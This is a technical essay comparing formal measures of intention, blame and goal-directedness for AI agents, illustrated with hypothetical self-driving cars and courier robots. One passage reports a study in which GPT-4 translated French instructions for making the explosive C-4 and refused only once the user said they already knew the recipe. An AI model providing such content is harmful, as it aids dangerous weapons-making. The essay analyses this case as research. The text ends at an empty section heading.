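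Cano Córdoba says that the experiment only showcases the method, and that a more thorough validation would need human subjects to judge the intentions of different agents. Researchers could then compare these judgements with the scores. Such a study would be worth doing, but it would test whether the measures agree with people, who can misread a driver too. In a complementary blind test, one team would program the drivers and another would score them without knowing which was which. The drivers would include difficult cases, such as a harmful driver that seldom acts on its aim and a reckless one that drives fast.

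### Making the comparison fair

Scores for different agents are comparable only if the investigator uses the same model and the same target event for all of them. If "collision" includes passing within 5 m of a pedestrian for one car but requires contact for another, their quotients measure different things.

The agents also have to be scored against the same set of comparison policies, Π, which has to contain all of them. Suppose one investigator scores B against only A and B, and another scores D against all four drivers in the hand model. B and D both get a quotient of 0, although B's chance of a crash from Far is 0.30 and D's is 0.06.

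The published table also breaks the rule that all agents should face the same scenarios. Scope doesn't depend on the agent, so the three different values in the table (0.52, 0.64 and 0.50) don't reflect any difference between the drivers. They differ because the loop drew different scenarios for each driver and stopped at different times. The cautious driver probably needed 26 traces instead of 21 only because its sample happened to have slightly less scope. The reference trace also counts for about 5% of the opportunistic driver's average and 1% of the reckless driver's.

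This is unlikely to have changed the order of the three drivers, because their quotients are far apart. The opportunistic driver's quotient rose from 0.73 on the reference trace to 0.86 at the end, a much smaller difference than the 0.33 between it and the reckless driver. With more similar drivers, the choice of scenarios could decide which one looked worse. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also plotted 100 altered traces for each driver. Using equal numbers of traces makes for a better comparison, provided that the traces are the same for every driver.

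Using the same scenarios has another advantage, which becomes clear on subtracting one driver's quotient from another's. For two policies π and π′ scored on the same states, with each state weighted by its scope,

ρ_π − ρ_π′ = Σ (P_π − P_π′) / Σ (P_max − P_min)

P_min has dropped out of the numerator, and the denominator is the same for every driver, so the order of the drivers depends only on their own chances of reaching the event, added up over the states. The choice of comparison policies can change the verdicts and the size of the gaps between drivers, but not their ranking. Using the same scenarios for every driver also saves work, because P_max and P_min need calculating only once per scenario. Three drivers take five calculations instead of nine.

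That result requires weighting by scope across traces as well as within them, which the published description leaves open. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take driver B, who coasts and then brakes, and the malicious driver from the earlier example, here called E, who copies A on wet roads and D on dry ones. The investigator scores both on one wet trace, whose two states have a total scope of 0.44, and one dry trace, where the total is 1.44:

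| Driver | Quotient, wet road | Quotient, dry road | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.545 | 0.167 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The plain average makes E look worse, and the weighted average makes B look slightly worse. Even the best driver often crashes on the wet road, so E's malice there adds little to the danger, and the weighted average reflects this. The plain average counts both roads equally, which makes E's malice easier to see but also magnifies any error in the wet-road model. Neither average is a good summary of a driver who behaves in opposite ways on the two roads, so the separate quotients are more informative.

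### When two agents cause the harm together

So far, only one driver at a time has made choices, and the pedestrian has been part of the environment. The method treats other vehicles the same way, so to score one car, the investigator builds the other car's behaviour into the transition probabilities. Cano Córdoba defends this by arguing that, as long as the probabilities are accurate, it makes no difference to an agent whether a sophisticated policy or chance governs the others. This is correct for calculating the agent's chance of reaching the event. But P_max and P_min then show only what one car could have changed while the other's behaviour stayed the same, which can give strange results when the outcome depends on both.

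Two cars approach a junction and crash because neither yields, though either could have prevented the crash by yielding. To score the first car, the investigator fixes the second car's choice to drive on. The first car was then certain to crash if it drove on and certain to avoid the crash if it yielded. So P_max is 1, P_min is 0 and P_π is 1, which gives a scope of 1 and a quotient of 1. The calculation for the second car is identical, and both get the verdict "intentional".

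Yet each car may have driven on because it expected the other to yield. Suppose the first car's software predicted that the other would yield 95 times in 100. In a model built on that prediction, the probability of a crash is 0.05 if the car drives on and 0 if it yields. The quotient is still 1, because driving on is still the more dangerous choice, but the scope falls to 0.05, which is too low to support a verdict. If the investigator can recover the car's predictions, it is worth running both this model and the original one, since the original measures the effect of the car's choice and this one measures the effect the car could have expected.

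Two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane, so close that they will crash unless both brake, and neither does. With the second car's choice fixed, the first car crashes whether it brakes or not, so P_max and P_min are both 1, the scope is 0 and the quotient is undefined. The same is true of the second car. No verdict is possible about either car, although together they could have prevented the crash.

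Changing the road's condition won't help if the second car still fails to brake. The investigator could instead vary the second car's behaviour, as the driving experiment varied the pedestrian's hesitancy. If the second car had braked, the first car's choice would have decided the outcome, and its scope would be 1. If the first car still drives on in that scenario, its quotient is 1. If it had originally driven on only because it could see that braking was pointless, it would now brake, and its quotient would be 0.

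One can also treat the two cars as a single agent that chooses both actions. The pair has a P_min of 0, a P_max of 1 and a P_π of 1, so its scope and quotient are both 1. But the pair would get the verdict "intentional" even if the cars had never exchanged a signal. Cano Córdoba notes that shared intentions would require extending the method to several agents, which he leaves aside.

He also leaves aside what the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call responsibility voids, which he describes as situations where a group should be held accountable for an outcome that no individual member intended. The head-on crash partly resembles one, since the measures give evidence against the pair but not against either car. In a true void, however, neither car intended the crash, whereas a scope of 0 does not rule out that one or both did.

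### Dividing responsibility among the agents

Two other approaches start with what groups could have prevented and then divide responsibility among their members. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes events as a game tree of player moves and chance moves, where a player may not know exactly which position the game has reached. It defines three ways a group can be responsible for an event. Each requires the group to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it would meet the condition.

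- **Forward responsibility:** from the start, the group has a joint strategy that guarantees avoiding the event, whatever everyone else does.
- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in the actual course of events, the group could still have guaranteed avoiding the event, given what its members knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** different choices by the group would have avoided the event if the other players' strategies and the chance events that occurred had stayed the same.

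One of their examples shows why knowledge matters. Ten marksmen form a firing squad, and exactly one rifle holds a live bullet. Because nobody knows which one, only all ten together could have made sure that the prisoner survived, so each has a tenth of the strategic responsibility. The marksman who fired the live bullet has all the causal responsibility.

Baier and colleagues calculate these individual shares using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. Players join a group one at a time, and a player is decisive if their arrival first makes the group able to prevent the event. Each player's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which they are decisive. At the junction, the first car to join is enough, so each car is decisive in half of the orders. In the narrow lane, the second car to join is decisive, so each share is again one half. Shares can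 also be unequal. If avoiding a crash required a truck and at least one of two cars to brake, the truck would be decisive in four of the six orders and each car in one.

The narrow lane is therefore not a void in this theory. A void, in which every player's share is 0, arises only when the players' actions are irrelevant to the event or when all the players together can't guarantee avoiding it. The second condition is a serious limitation for traffic, because nobody in the hand model can guarantee avoiding a crash. Even the careful driver D has a 0.06 chance of one from Far. Driver A, who does everything possible to crash, would therefore have a forward and strategic responsibility of 0.

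In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) avoid this problem by using expected results instead of guarantees. They study an MDP in which several agents act at once towards a shared reward. The total blame to distribute is the best expected reward the agents could have achieved together minus the expected reward of their actual policies. If a crash has a reward of −1 and everything else 0, without discounting, the total blame equals the actual probability of a crash minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved. For a single car, with the other's policy fixed, the corresponding difference is P_π − P_min, the numerator of the intention quotient.

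They compare several ways of assigning blame. The simplest, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made on its own. The Shapley value averages the improvement that an agent adds to every possible group. Their own proposal, average participation, takes every possible group, divides the improvement it could have made equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group, and averages the results. In the two crashes, each car's blame is as follows:

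| Method | Junction (either could prevent it) | Narrow lane (only both could) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Marginal contribution has the same problem as the intention measures. It assigns a total blame of 2 for one crash at the junction, and none in the narrow lane. The Shapley value always assigns the right total. Average participation never assigns too much, but in the narrow lane it assigns only a third of the blame.

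The Shapley value has a different fault. It can assign an agent more blame for behaving better. Suppose the first car can either keep going or stop. If it stops, the chance of a crash is 0.20 whatever the second car does. If it keeps going, the chance is 0 when the second car drives carefully and 0.30 when it drives carelessly. Here the second car drives carelessly, so stopping is the better choice. Yet the first car's Shapley blame is 0.05 if it keeps going and 0.10 if it stops, because stopping would have been the worse choice if the second car had been careful. By contrast, stopping instead of keeping going lowers its blame from 0.10 to 0 under marginal contribution, and from 0.083 to 0.033 under average participation.

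Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this conflict has no complete solution, because no method can at once distribute exactly the right total, treat equal contributors equally, leave agents who contributed nothing without blame, and never blame an agent more for an improvement. In one of their experiments, four agents fail to earn a reward that requires at least *m* of them to choose a certain action. Marginal contribution assigns too much blame in total when *m* is 1, as at the junction, and none when *m* is 2. The Shapley total is correct in both cases. In another experiment, one agent can override a second agent's moves, and it plans using a prediction of what the second will do. Under the Shapley value, the first agent's blame is not lowest when this prediction is accurate, which would give a developer the wrong incentive.

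They also consider cases where the investigator can only estimate the agents' policies. In their experiments, applying the Shapley value to a single best guess typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their alternative gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with any policy it might plausibly have had. No agent then gets more blame than it would if its policy were known, but some of the total blame goes unassigned.

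Neither approach measures what the agents were aiming at, and Baier and colleagues explicitly set intent aside. In the narrow lane, each car's Shapley share is one half whether both were trying to collide or both were inattentive. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would have to find out what each car does when the other brakes.

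## Judging whether a score shows intention

A quotient near 1 shows that an agent made the event about as likely as it could. An agent can do that without intending the event if it misunderstood its situation or the event was a side effect of something else it wanted.

### An agent with false beliefs

Cano Córdoba's example of a misunderstanding is a car that misreads a speed-limit sign of 30 as 80. Suppose the target event is driving at least 10 km/h over the limit. The car passes the sign at 78 km/h, as a car trying to speed would, and gets a quotient of about 1, even though its planner was keeping it under a limit of 80.

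The intention quotient cannot represent this mistake, because the state contains the true limit and the policy maps the state directly to an action. The policy therefore combines the faulty sign reader and the law-abiding planner into a single rule: drive at 78 where the limit is 30. One reply is that such a car is functionally equivalent to an intentional speeder. This is true for anybody crossing that road, and a regulator deciding whether to take the car off the road that day needn't consider how its software read the sign.

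But the equivalence holds only where the two cars behave alike. An investigator could test them on four roads with limits of 30, 50, 70 and 100, each with the same scope. If the fault affects only signs for 30, the mistaken car has a quotient of 1 on one road and 0 on the other three. Its average is 0.25, which is "non-intentional", while the deliberate speeder scores 1 on all four. So altered scenarios can expose the mistake, if the investigator thinks to vary the sign.

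If the fault adds 50 to every limit, both cars speed everywhere and no choice of road will tell them apart. The investigator would then have to give the planner the correct limit directly, from a map for example. Only the mistaken car would slow down. The repairs also differ, since the mistaken car needs a new sign reader and the speeder needs a new objective. The reply is right about danger, but it doesn't show that the mistaken car intended to speed.

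False beliefs can also hide an intention. A driver that means to hit a pedestrian but misjudges the pedestrian's position may accelerate at the wrong moment and get a quotient near 0.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, judge an agent's intention by what it actually believed, but let the investigator judge its blame by what it should have believed. Their examples are a driver who has drunk several beers and thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings supplied with it. On this approach, the car's intention would be judged by the speed limit of 80 it believed was in force, and its blame by the limit of 30 that a working sign reader would have reported.

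### Negligence and recklessness

A quotient between the two thresholds does not necessarily indicate one of the lesser kinds of fault. Criminal law treats intentional harm as the worst, followed by harm done knowingly, recklessly and negligently (Ashton and Franklin, *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, 2025), but this ranking may not match the scale from 1 to 0.

But the legal categories differ in kind, and the quotient doesn't measure what defines negligence or recklessness. Negligence means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

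Driver B, who coasts in Far and brakes in Near, shows the trouble with using the quotient to measure negligence. The careful driver D serves as the standard of reasonable driving. On the dry road, the chance of a crash from Far is 0.30 for B and 0.06 for D. On the wet road, it is 0.80 for B and 0.56 for D. B's carelessness adds 0.24 to the chance of a crash on both roads, but B's quotient rises from 0.286 on the dry road to 0.706 on the wet one because the best and worst drivers' chances of a crash are closer together there.

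Ordinary negligence may not reach the middle of the scale. Suppose a careful driver has a 0.001 chance of hitting somebody, a driver who doesn't watch the road has a 0.01 chance, and one who aims at people has a 0.90 chance. The inattentive driver is ten times as dangerous as the careful one, but has a quotient of only 0.01, so the driving would count as non-intentional behaviour with ample scope. For negligence, the difference between the agent's probability and a reasonable driver's is more useful. This requires deciding what a reasonable driver would do, which courts already do.

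Recklessness depends on what the agent knew. The driver that scored 0.53 in the crosswalk experiment ignored the pedestrian's position. If its software never estimated the risk, it can't have taken the risk knowingly, so the fault looks more like negligence by its designers, even though the driver's name suggests recklessness. Driver C has a similar score, 0.5, but gets it by braking at first and then accelerating toward the pedestrian.

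### A side effect with a quotient of 1

A courier robot delivers parcels to a house behind a lawn. Crossing the lawn takes three minutes and always damages the grass, while the path takes five minutes and damages nothing. The robot's only goal is to deliver quickly, so it crosses the lawn.

For the event "the lawn is damaged", P_π and P_max are 1 and P_min is 0. The scope and the quotient are therefore both 1, the clearest "intentional" result the method can produce. The model contains no errors here, and the courier robot has no false beliefs. Cano Córdoba argued that an agent with an intention will stay close to the maximum, but this example shows that an agent can reach the maximum without intending the event.

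Altered scenarios help only if they separate the damage from the speed. For example, a courier might cross the lawn in eight deliveries, where that is quicker, and take the path in two others, where a locked gate makes the lawn slower. Its average quotient for damage is 0.8, still above the published threshold of 0.75. The two locked-gate deliveries are the informative ones, because a courier that intended the damage would have crossed the lawn anyway. An investigator who suspects a side effect should deliberately look for such scenarios and report them separately.

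The investigator can also check the score by restricting the comparison policies. If they remove every route slower than the courier's, only the route across the lawn remains and the scope falls to 0, so there is no evidence left to explain. If a second three-minute route had avoided the grass, the scope would still be 1, and the choice of the lawn would need explaining. This check works only if the investigator already has a good idea of the courier's real goal.

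### Intention defined by utilities

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the goal. They describe the agent's epistemic state by a set of possible causal models, a probability for each model, and a utility function that assigns a number to every complete outcome. A causal model is a set of equations by which some variables determine others, so it can be used to work out what would have happened if one variable had been different.

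An agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable O if O belongs to a set of variables O′ that passes two tests:

- **EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values that *a* would give it)**, where EU is expected utility and the maximum runs over a chosen reference set of other actions.
- No smaller part of O′ satisfies the same inequality.

In other words, once the agent has the outcomes it wants, it no longer has a reason to prefer *a*. An agent that intends to affect O intends a *particular* value of O if that value is among those it thinks possible and none of them has a higher expected utility. Without this second step, a surgeon who operates to save a patient and loses him would count as intending the patient's death, because he intended to affect whether the patient lived.

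Three couriers each lose 1 unit of utility per minute. One doesn't care about the grass, one regrets damaging it (−1), and one enjoys damaging it (+1). All three cross the lawn, so they all have a quotient of 1.

| Courier | Utility of crossing | Path | Path, grass damaged anyway | Path, arriving in 3 minutes anyway | Path, both guaranteed | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | −3 | −5 | −5 | −3 | −3 | Speed |
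| Regretful | −4 | −5 | −6 | −3 | −4 | Speed |
| Spiteful | −2 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | Speed and damage |

For the indifferent and regretful couriers, guaranteeing a quick arrival is enough to make the path at least as good as crossing, so they do not intend the damage. For the spiteful courier, the path is as good as crossing only if both the quick arrival and the damage are guaranteed, so it intends both.

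The result depends on how the investigator draws the causal model. In the table, damage and arrival time are separate effects of crossing. Suppose the investigator instead uses one variable, "lawn damaged", for both the crossing and its effect on the grass, and lets arrival time depend on it. Fixing that variable then guarantees a three-minute delivery, so even the indifferent courier intends the damage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where hitting one man stops the trolley before it reaches five others. The person who diverted the trolley intended only the hit if "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, but intended the death if a single variable covers both. They consider the single variable appropriate if the agent can't even imagine one without the other.

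The result also depends on the choice of reference set, much as the quotient depends on the choice of Π. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. With the utilities they assign, saving George comes out slightly ahead. If the reference set contains only "do nothing", the agent counts as intending to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, the agent counts as intending to spare the shoes as well.

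### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately. For an outcome φ, they compare the action *a* with each alternative a′:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

They then reduce this difference if the alternative would have cost more:

**blame(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N**

Here c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any cost. The degree of blameworthiness for φ is the largest of these values over all alternatives. When N is large, cost does little to reduce blameworthiness.

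For the courier, δ is 1 − 0 = 1. If each minute beyond the third has a cost of 1, the path has a cost of 2. The courier's blame for the lawn is then 0.8 with N = 10 and 0.2 with N = 2.5. The regretful and spiteful couriers get the same figures if the same costs apply, because this formula has no term for whether the agent wanted the damage.

If cost is ignored, blame for a whole policy is P_π − P_min, as it was for a single car under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition. This suggests reading the quotient more modestly, as the share of avoidable risk that the agent chose to leave in place. The courier left all of that risk in place, which is a fair criticism whatever its motives.

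Intention can also exist without blame. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that if Black was certain to succeed, Jones intended the death but his degree of blameworthiness is 0. The intention quotient can't detect Jones's intention either, because Smith dies under every policy and the scope is therefore 0.

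### What the agent does when the outcome is guaranteed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on the same idea but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Their formal condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂:

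**E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, as they would be under π]**

U is total utility, and a setting is one possible outcome of all the chance factors. Both Y and W must be minimal, so they include nothing irrelevant.

The settings are needed because an agent may get what it wants by luck. Suppose a recommender system gains utility whenever a user keeps watching, and gains the most when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends the user to keep watching only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues get the sensible answer, that the system intends the watching its recommendations cause but not the watching it can't influence. They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual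 cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The courier's case doesn't need this refinement. Guaranteed damage wouldn't make the path as good as the lawn, so the damage is unintended.

Since investigators rarely know an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. The investigator guarantees the outcome in the real environment, and if the agent then changes its policy, it intended the outcome. As before, the set of guaranteed outcomes has to be minimal. They prove that this definition matches the utility-based one if the agent is optimal under every such intervention and switches to the alternative policy when the two policies are equally good.

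To test whether the courier intends to damage the lawn, an investigator could dig up the lawn beforehand. The indifferent courier still crosses, so it didn't intend the damage. This distinguishes it from a vandal who cares only about damaging the lawn and now has no reason to cross. However, the scenario is useless for Cano Córdoba's method, because the scope is 0 once the lawn is damaged.

The spiteful courier's intention is harder to detect because it would still cross the lawn to save time even if the lawn were already ruined. Only guaranteeing both the damage and the quick arrival would remove its reasons for crossing. Ten candidate outcomes give 1,023 combinations to test, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice.

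### Applying the test to trained agents

Ward and colleagues reinterpret other researchers' published results on reinforcement learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end. Getting the coin therefore wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

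If both agents played well on the original levels, each would have a quotient near 1 for reaching the coin. Reaching the coin was a side effect for one of them, as the lawn was for the courier, and only moving the coin revealed this.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt and checking whether the meaning of the reply changed. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

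In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana". So it counted as intending both the intermediate step and the goal.

These are single demonstrations without success rates, and one of them went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped when the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the text was about C-4 until the user said so, as in the example of the car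 with the sign. Or it may have understood all along, and the user's mention of C-4 led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

The added sentence guaranteed the outcome, but it also told GPT-4 that the text was about C-4. A useful control would have the user mention that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know the recipe. If GPT-4 also refused in that case, the refusal would not show whether it had intended the user to learn the recipe.

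All these tests concern *direct* intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends. Ward and colleagues give the example of a person who bombs an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it and so indirectly intends to kill the people on board. Under that rule, the courier might well have indirectly intended to damage the lawn, if it knew the damage would happen. But the test would have to use P_π instead of the quotient, because the damage must be almost certain and a quotient of 1 doesn't guarantee that.

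### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to something is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function that the agent might be pursuing.
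2. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, find the most random policy that attains it. In an MDP, these policies have a simple form. In state s, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q is roughly the utility to expect after taking a. When β is 0 the policy is completely random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. A negative β favours bad actions.
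3. Choose the β whose policy best predicts the agent's actual choices.
4. Measure how much better this prediction is than assuming that every action is equally likely.

As a formula, with k actions available at each decision and natural logarithms:

**MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ]**

The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, the average log probability of its choices is −0.50 under the best prediction and −0.69 under random guessing, so its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible value for a single choice between two actions.

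Setting these figures beside the intention quotient for "the mouse gets the cheese" brings out how differently the two measures work:

| Chance of going to the cheese | Quotient | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that moves at random has a middling quotient and zero maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a quotient of 0, but it has the same MEG as one that always gets the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to policies that do worse than random would distinguish these two mice.

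MEG is also lower when the goal was easy to reach. Suppose there are ten routes to the house and nine of them cross the lawn. A courier that takes one of those nine has a quotient of 1 for the damage, but its MEG is log(1/9) − log(1/10) = 0.11, out of a possible 2.30, because nearly any choice would have had the same result. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent heads for a goal square while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the MEG of the best policy fell. MEG also fell when they made an agent choose more of its moves at random.

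With only two routes, though, MEG can't distinguish the courier's goal from its side effect from a single crossing, because "damage the lawn" and "arrive early" both score 0.69. The scores differ over the ten deliveries with the occasional locked gate. If the quicker route always saves the same time, "arrive early" predicts every choice and scores 6.93, while "damage the lawn" predicts eight choices out of ten and scores 1.93. The quotient for damage was 0.8 over the same deliveries, high enough for a verdict of "intentional". MEG gives the better explanation a much higher score, provided that the investigator includes it among the candidates.

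When no candidate utility function is available, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions over chosen variables. The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. If the investigator includes the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy looks perfectly goal-directed towards doing what it does. If the investigator leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Like the quotient, MEG requires the ability to try other policies in the environment.

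### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples that is easier to answer, they argue that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, so the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. But MEG is 0 for every policy in that case, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of goal-directedness. The quotient handles such cases through the scope.

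The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The same behaviour can fit many descriptions of an intention, and an investigator can always add another condition to a description. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, something to eat, or to keep the food from another mouse. Likewise, a driver that hit a pedestrian may have aimed at that person, at anybody, or at clearing the road.

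Part of the answer is to change the cheese or the pedestrian and test the descriptions where their predictions differ. No series of tests will exclude every alternative, but investigators of a collision only need to know whether the driver would have behaved differently if the collision had been irrelevant to its goal. They don't need the one true description of that goal.

They also object that these models treat everything except one agent as random. With a second mouse, each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, which soon becomes too much to compute. The crashes at the junction and in the narrow lane showed the same limit of single-agent scores. They suggest watching how agents behave in realistic simulations with several agents, without trying to detect goals first. They are still open to keeping the measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions and limit them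 to suitable settings.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, address the prior question of whether something is an agent at all. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before deciding whether a system has each of these properties, and they call the collection of choices a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be understood as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, so the observer needs some further principle to rule out that goal as meaningless. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

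The misread sign shows why the agent's boundary matters. If the agent is the whole car, it drives at 78 in a 30 zone, but if it is only the planner, it receives a limit of 80 and obeys it. The disagreement over functional equivalence is largely about where to draw that boundary.

A result that depends on a frame can still be definite once the frame is fixed. The purpose of an inquiry often narrows the choice of frame, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary. A court considering a manufacturer's liability has reason to draw the boundary around the product sold, while an engineer looking for the fault would draw it around each component in turn. Because the result depends on the frame, a report that a car "has an intention quotient of 0.84" is incomplete without the event, the comparison policies and the boundary.

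### Whether intention requires planning

A model-free reinforcement-learning agent never builds a model of its surroundings. After training, it looks up an action for the current state without predicting where that action will lead. Ashton and Franklin argue that such an agent can still have intentions. They compare its behaviour to what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, unlike the slow deliberation of System 2. Philosophers accept that people perform some habitual actions intentionally.

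They also cite a legal definition by Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about X if the person wants X, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition doesn't require planning, and a reward for X could plausibly stand in for wanting X.

Bratman, like Cohen and Levesque, treats planning as essential to intention. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of Cohen and Levesque, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring about that outcome. A lookup table has no plan, so it could not have intentions in this sense.

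The comparison with human habits is weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who requires that the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A commuter who drives to work out of habit once decided to take that job and that road, but a model-free agent never made such a decision. Extending the argument to machines means either dropping the requirement of consciousness or letting the developers' choice of reward stand in for the conscious intention, in which case the intention may belong to the developers.

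Duff's remaining conditions also fit many model-free agents only loosely. These agents estimate the reward that each action will bring, which is something like a belief about consequences. But the estimate is a single number that doesn't identify which outcome, such as a collision or a delivery, the reward is for. It is hard to see how the agent could act *because of* a belief about X when nothing in the estimate separates X from other sources of reward.

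The intention quotient gives a planner and a lookup table the same score if they choose the same actions, so in practice it fits the view of Ashton and Franklin. But the two kinds of agent can behave differently in new circumstances. If somebody else ruins the lawn, a vandal that plans can work out at once that crossing has become pointless, while one that uses a lookup table may keep crossing until further training changes its actions. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would then find that the planner intended to damage the lawn and the table-based agent did not, although both learned to cross because it damaged the lawn.

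In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts look for signs of commitment in behaviour without assuming that the agent has plans or any other mental state. They propose five measures from information theory, including how uncertain the agent's next action is given its surroundings, how well its past actions predict the next one, and how far it persists despite cues that made its action less likely. They don't treat any of these features alone as sufficient to show intention.

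Their approach fits poorly with the policies Cano Córdoba studies. If the record includes the whole state, a deterministic policy without memory leaves no uncertainty about the next action, so every such driver, including D and A, scores 0 on the first measure. The measures are also largely independent of the agent's goal, which is what is in dispute for the courier.

| Definition | What the investigator needs | Result for the courier that wants only speed |
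|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | The MDP, the policy, the event and the comparison policies | 1 for the damage, so "intentional" |
| Blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | The chance of damage under each action, the costs and N | 0.8 if N = 10, 0.2 if N = 2.5 |
| Intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | A causal model, the agent's beliefs and utilities, and reference actions | Damage not intended if it is a separate variable from the crossing |
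| Intention from utilities (Ward and colleagues) | The same, with outcomes distinguished by setting | Damage not intended |
| Intention from behaviour (Ward and colleagues) | The ability to guarantee outcomes and observe the response | Damage not intended, since it still crosses a ruined lawn |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | An environment for trying policies, and candidate utilities or variables | 0.69 for damage and for speed after one delivery; 1.93 and 6.93 after ten |
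| Want and belief (Duff, as used by Ashton and Franklin) | What the agent wants and believes, and whether it acts on the belief | Damage not intended, since it doesn't want it |
| Five information measures (Pandžić and colleagues) | A long record of actions and surroundings | No answer about the damage |

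## Judging which agent is safer

A city choosing between two self-driving cars wants to know which one would hurt fewer people. The intention quotient answers a different question, but its definition contains the probability of harm. Multiplying ρ = (P_π − P_min) / σ by σ and adding P_min gives

**P_π = P_min + σ × ρ**

P_min and σ depend on the state, the model, the target event and the comparison policies, but not on the agent. If two agents share all four and σ is above zero, the one with the lower quotient is also less likely to cause the harm. In the hand model, P_min is 0.06 and σ is 0.84 at the state Far. Driver B's quotient of 0.286 gives a crash probability of 0.30 and driver C's quotient of 0.143 gives 0.18, so C is safer than B from Far.

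### A worse score for the safer driver

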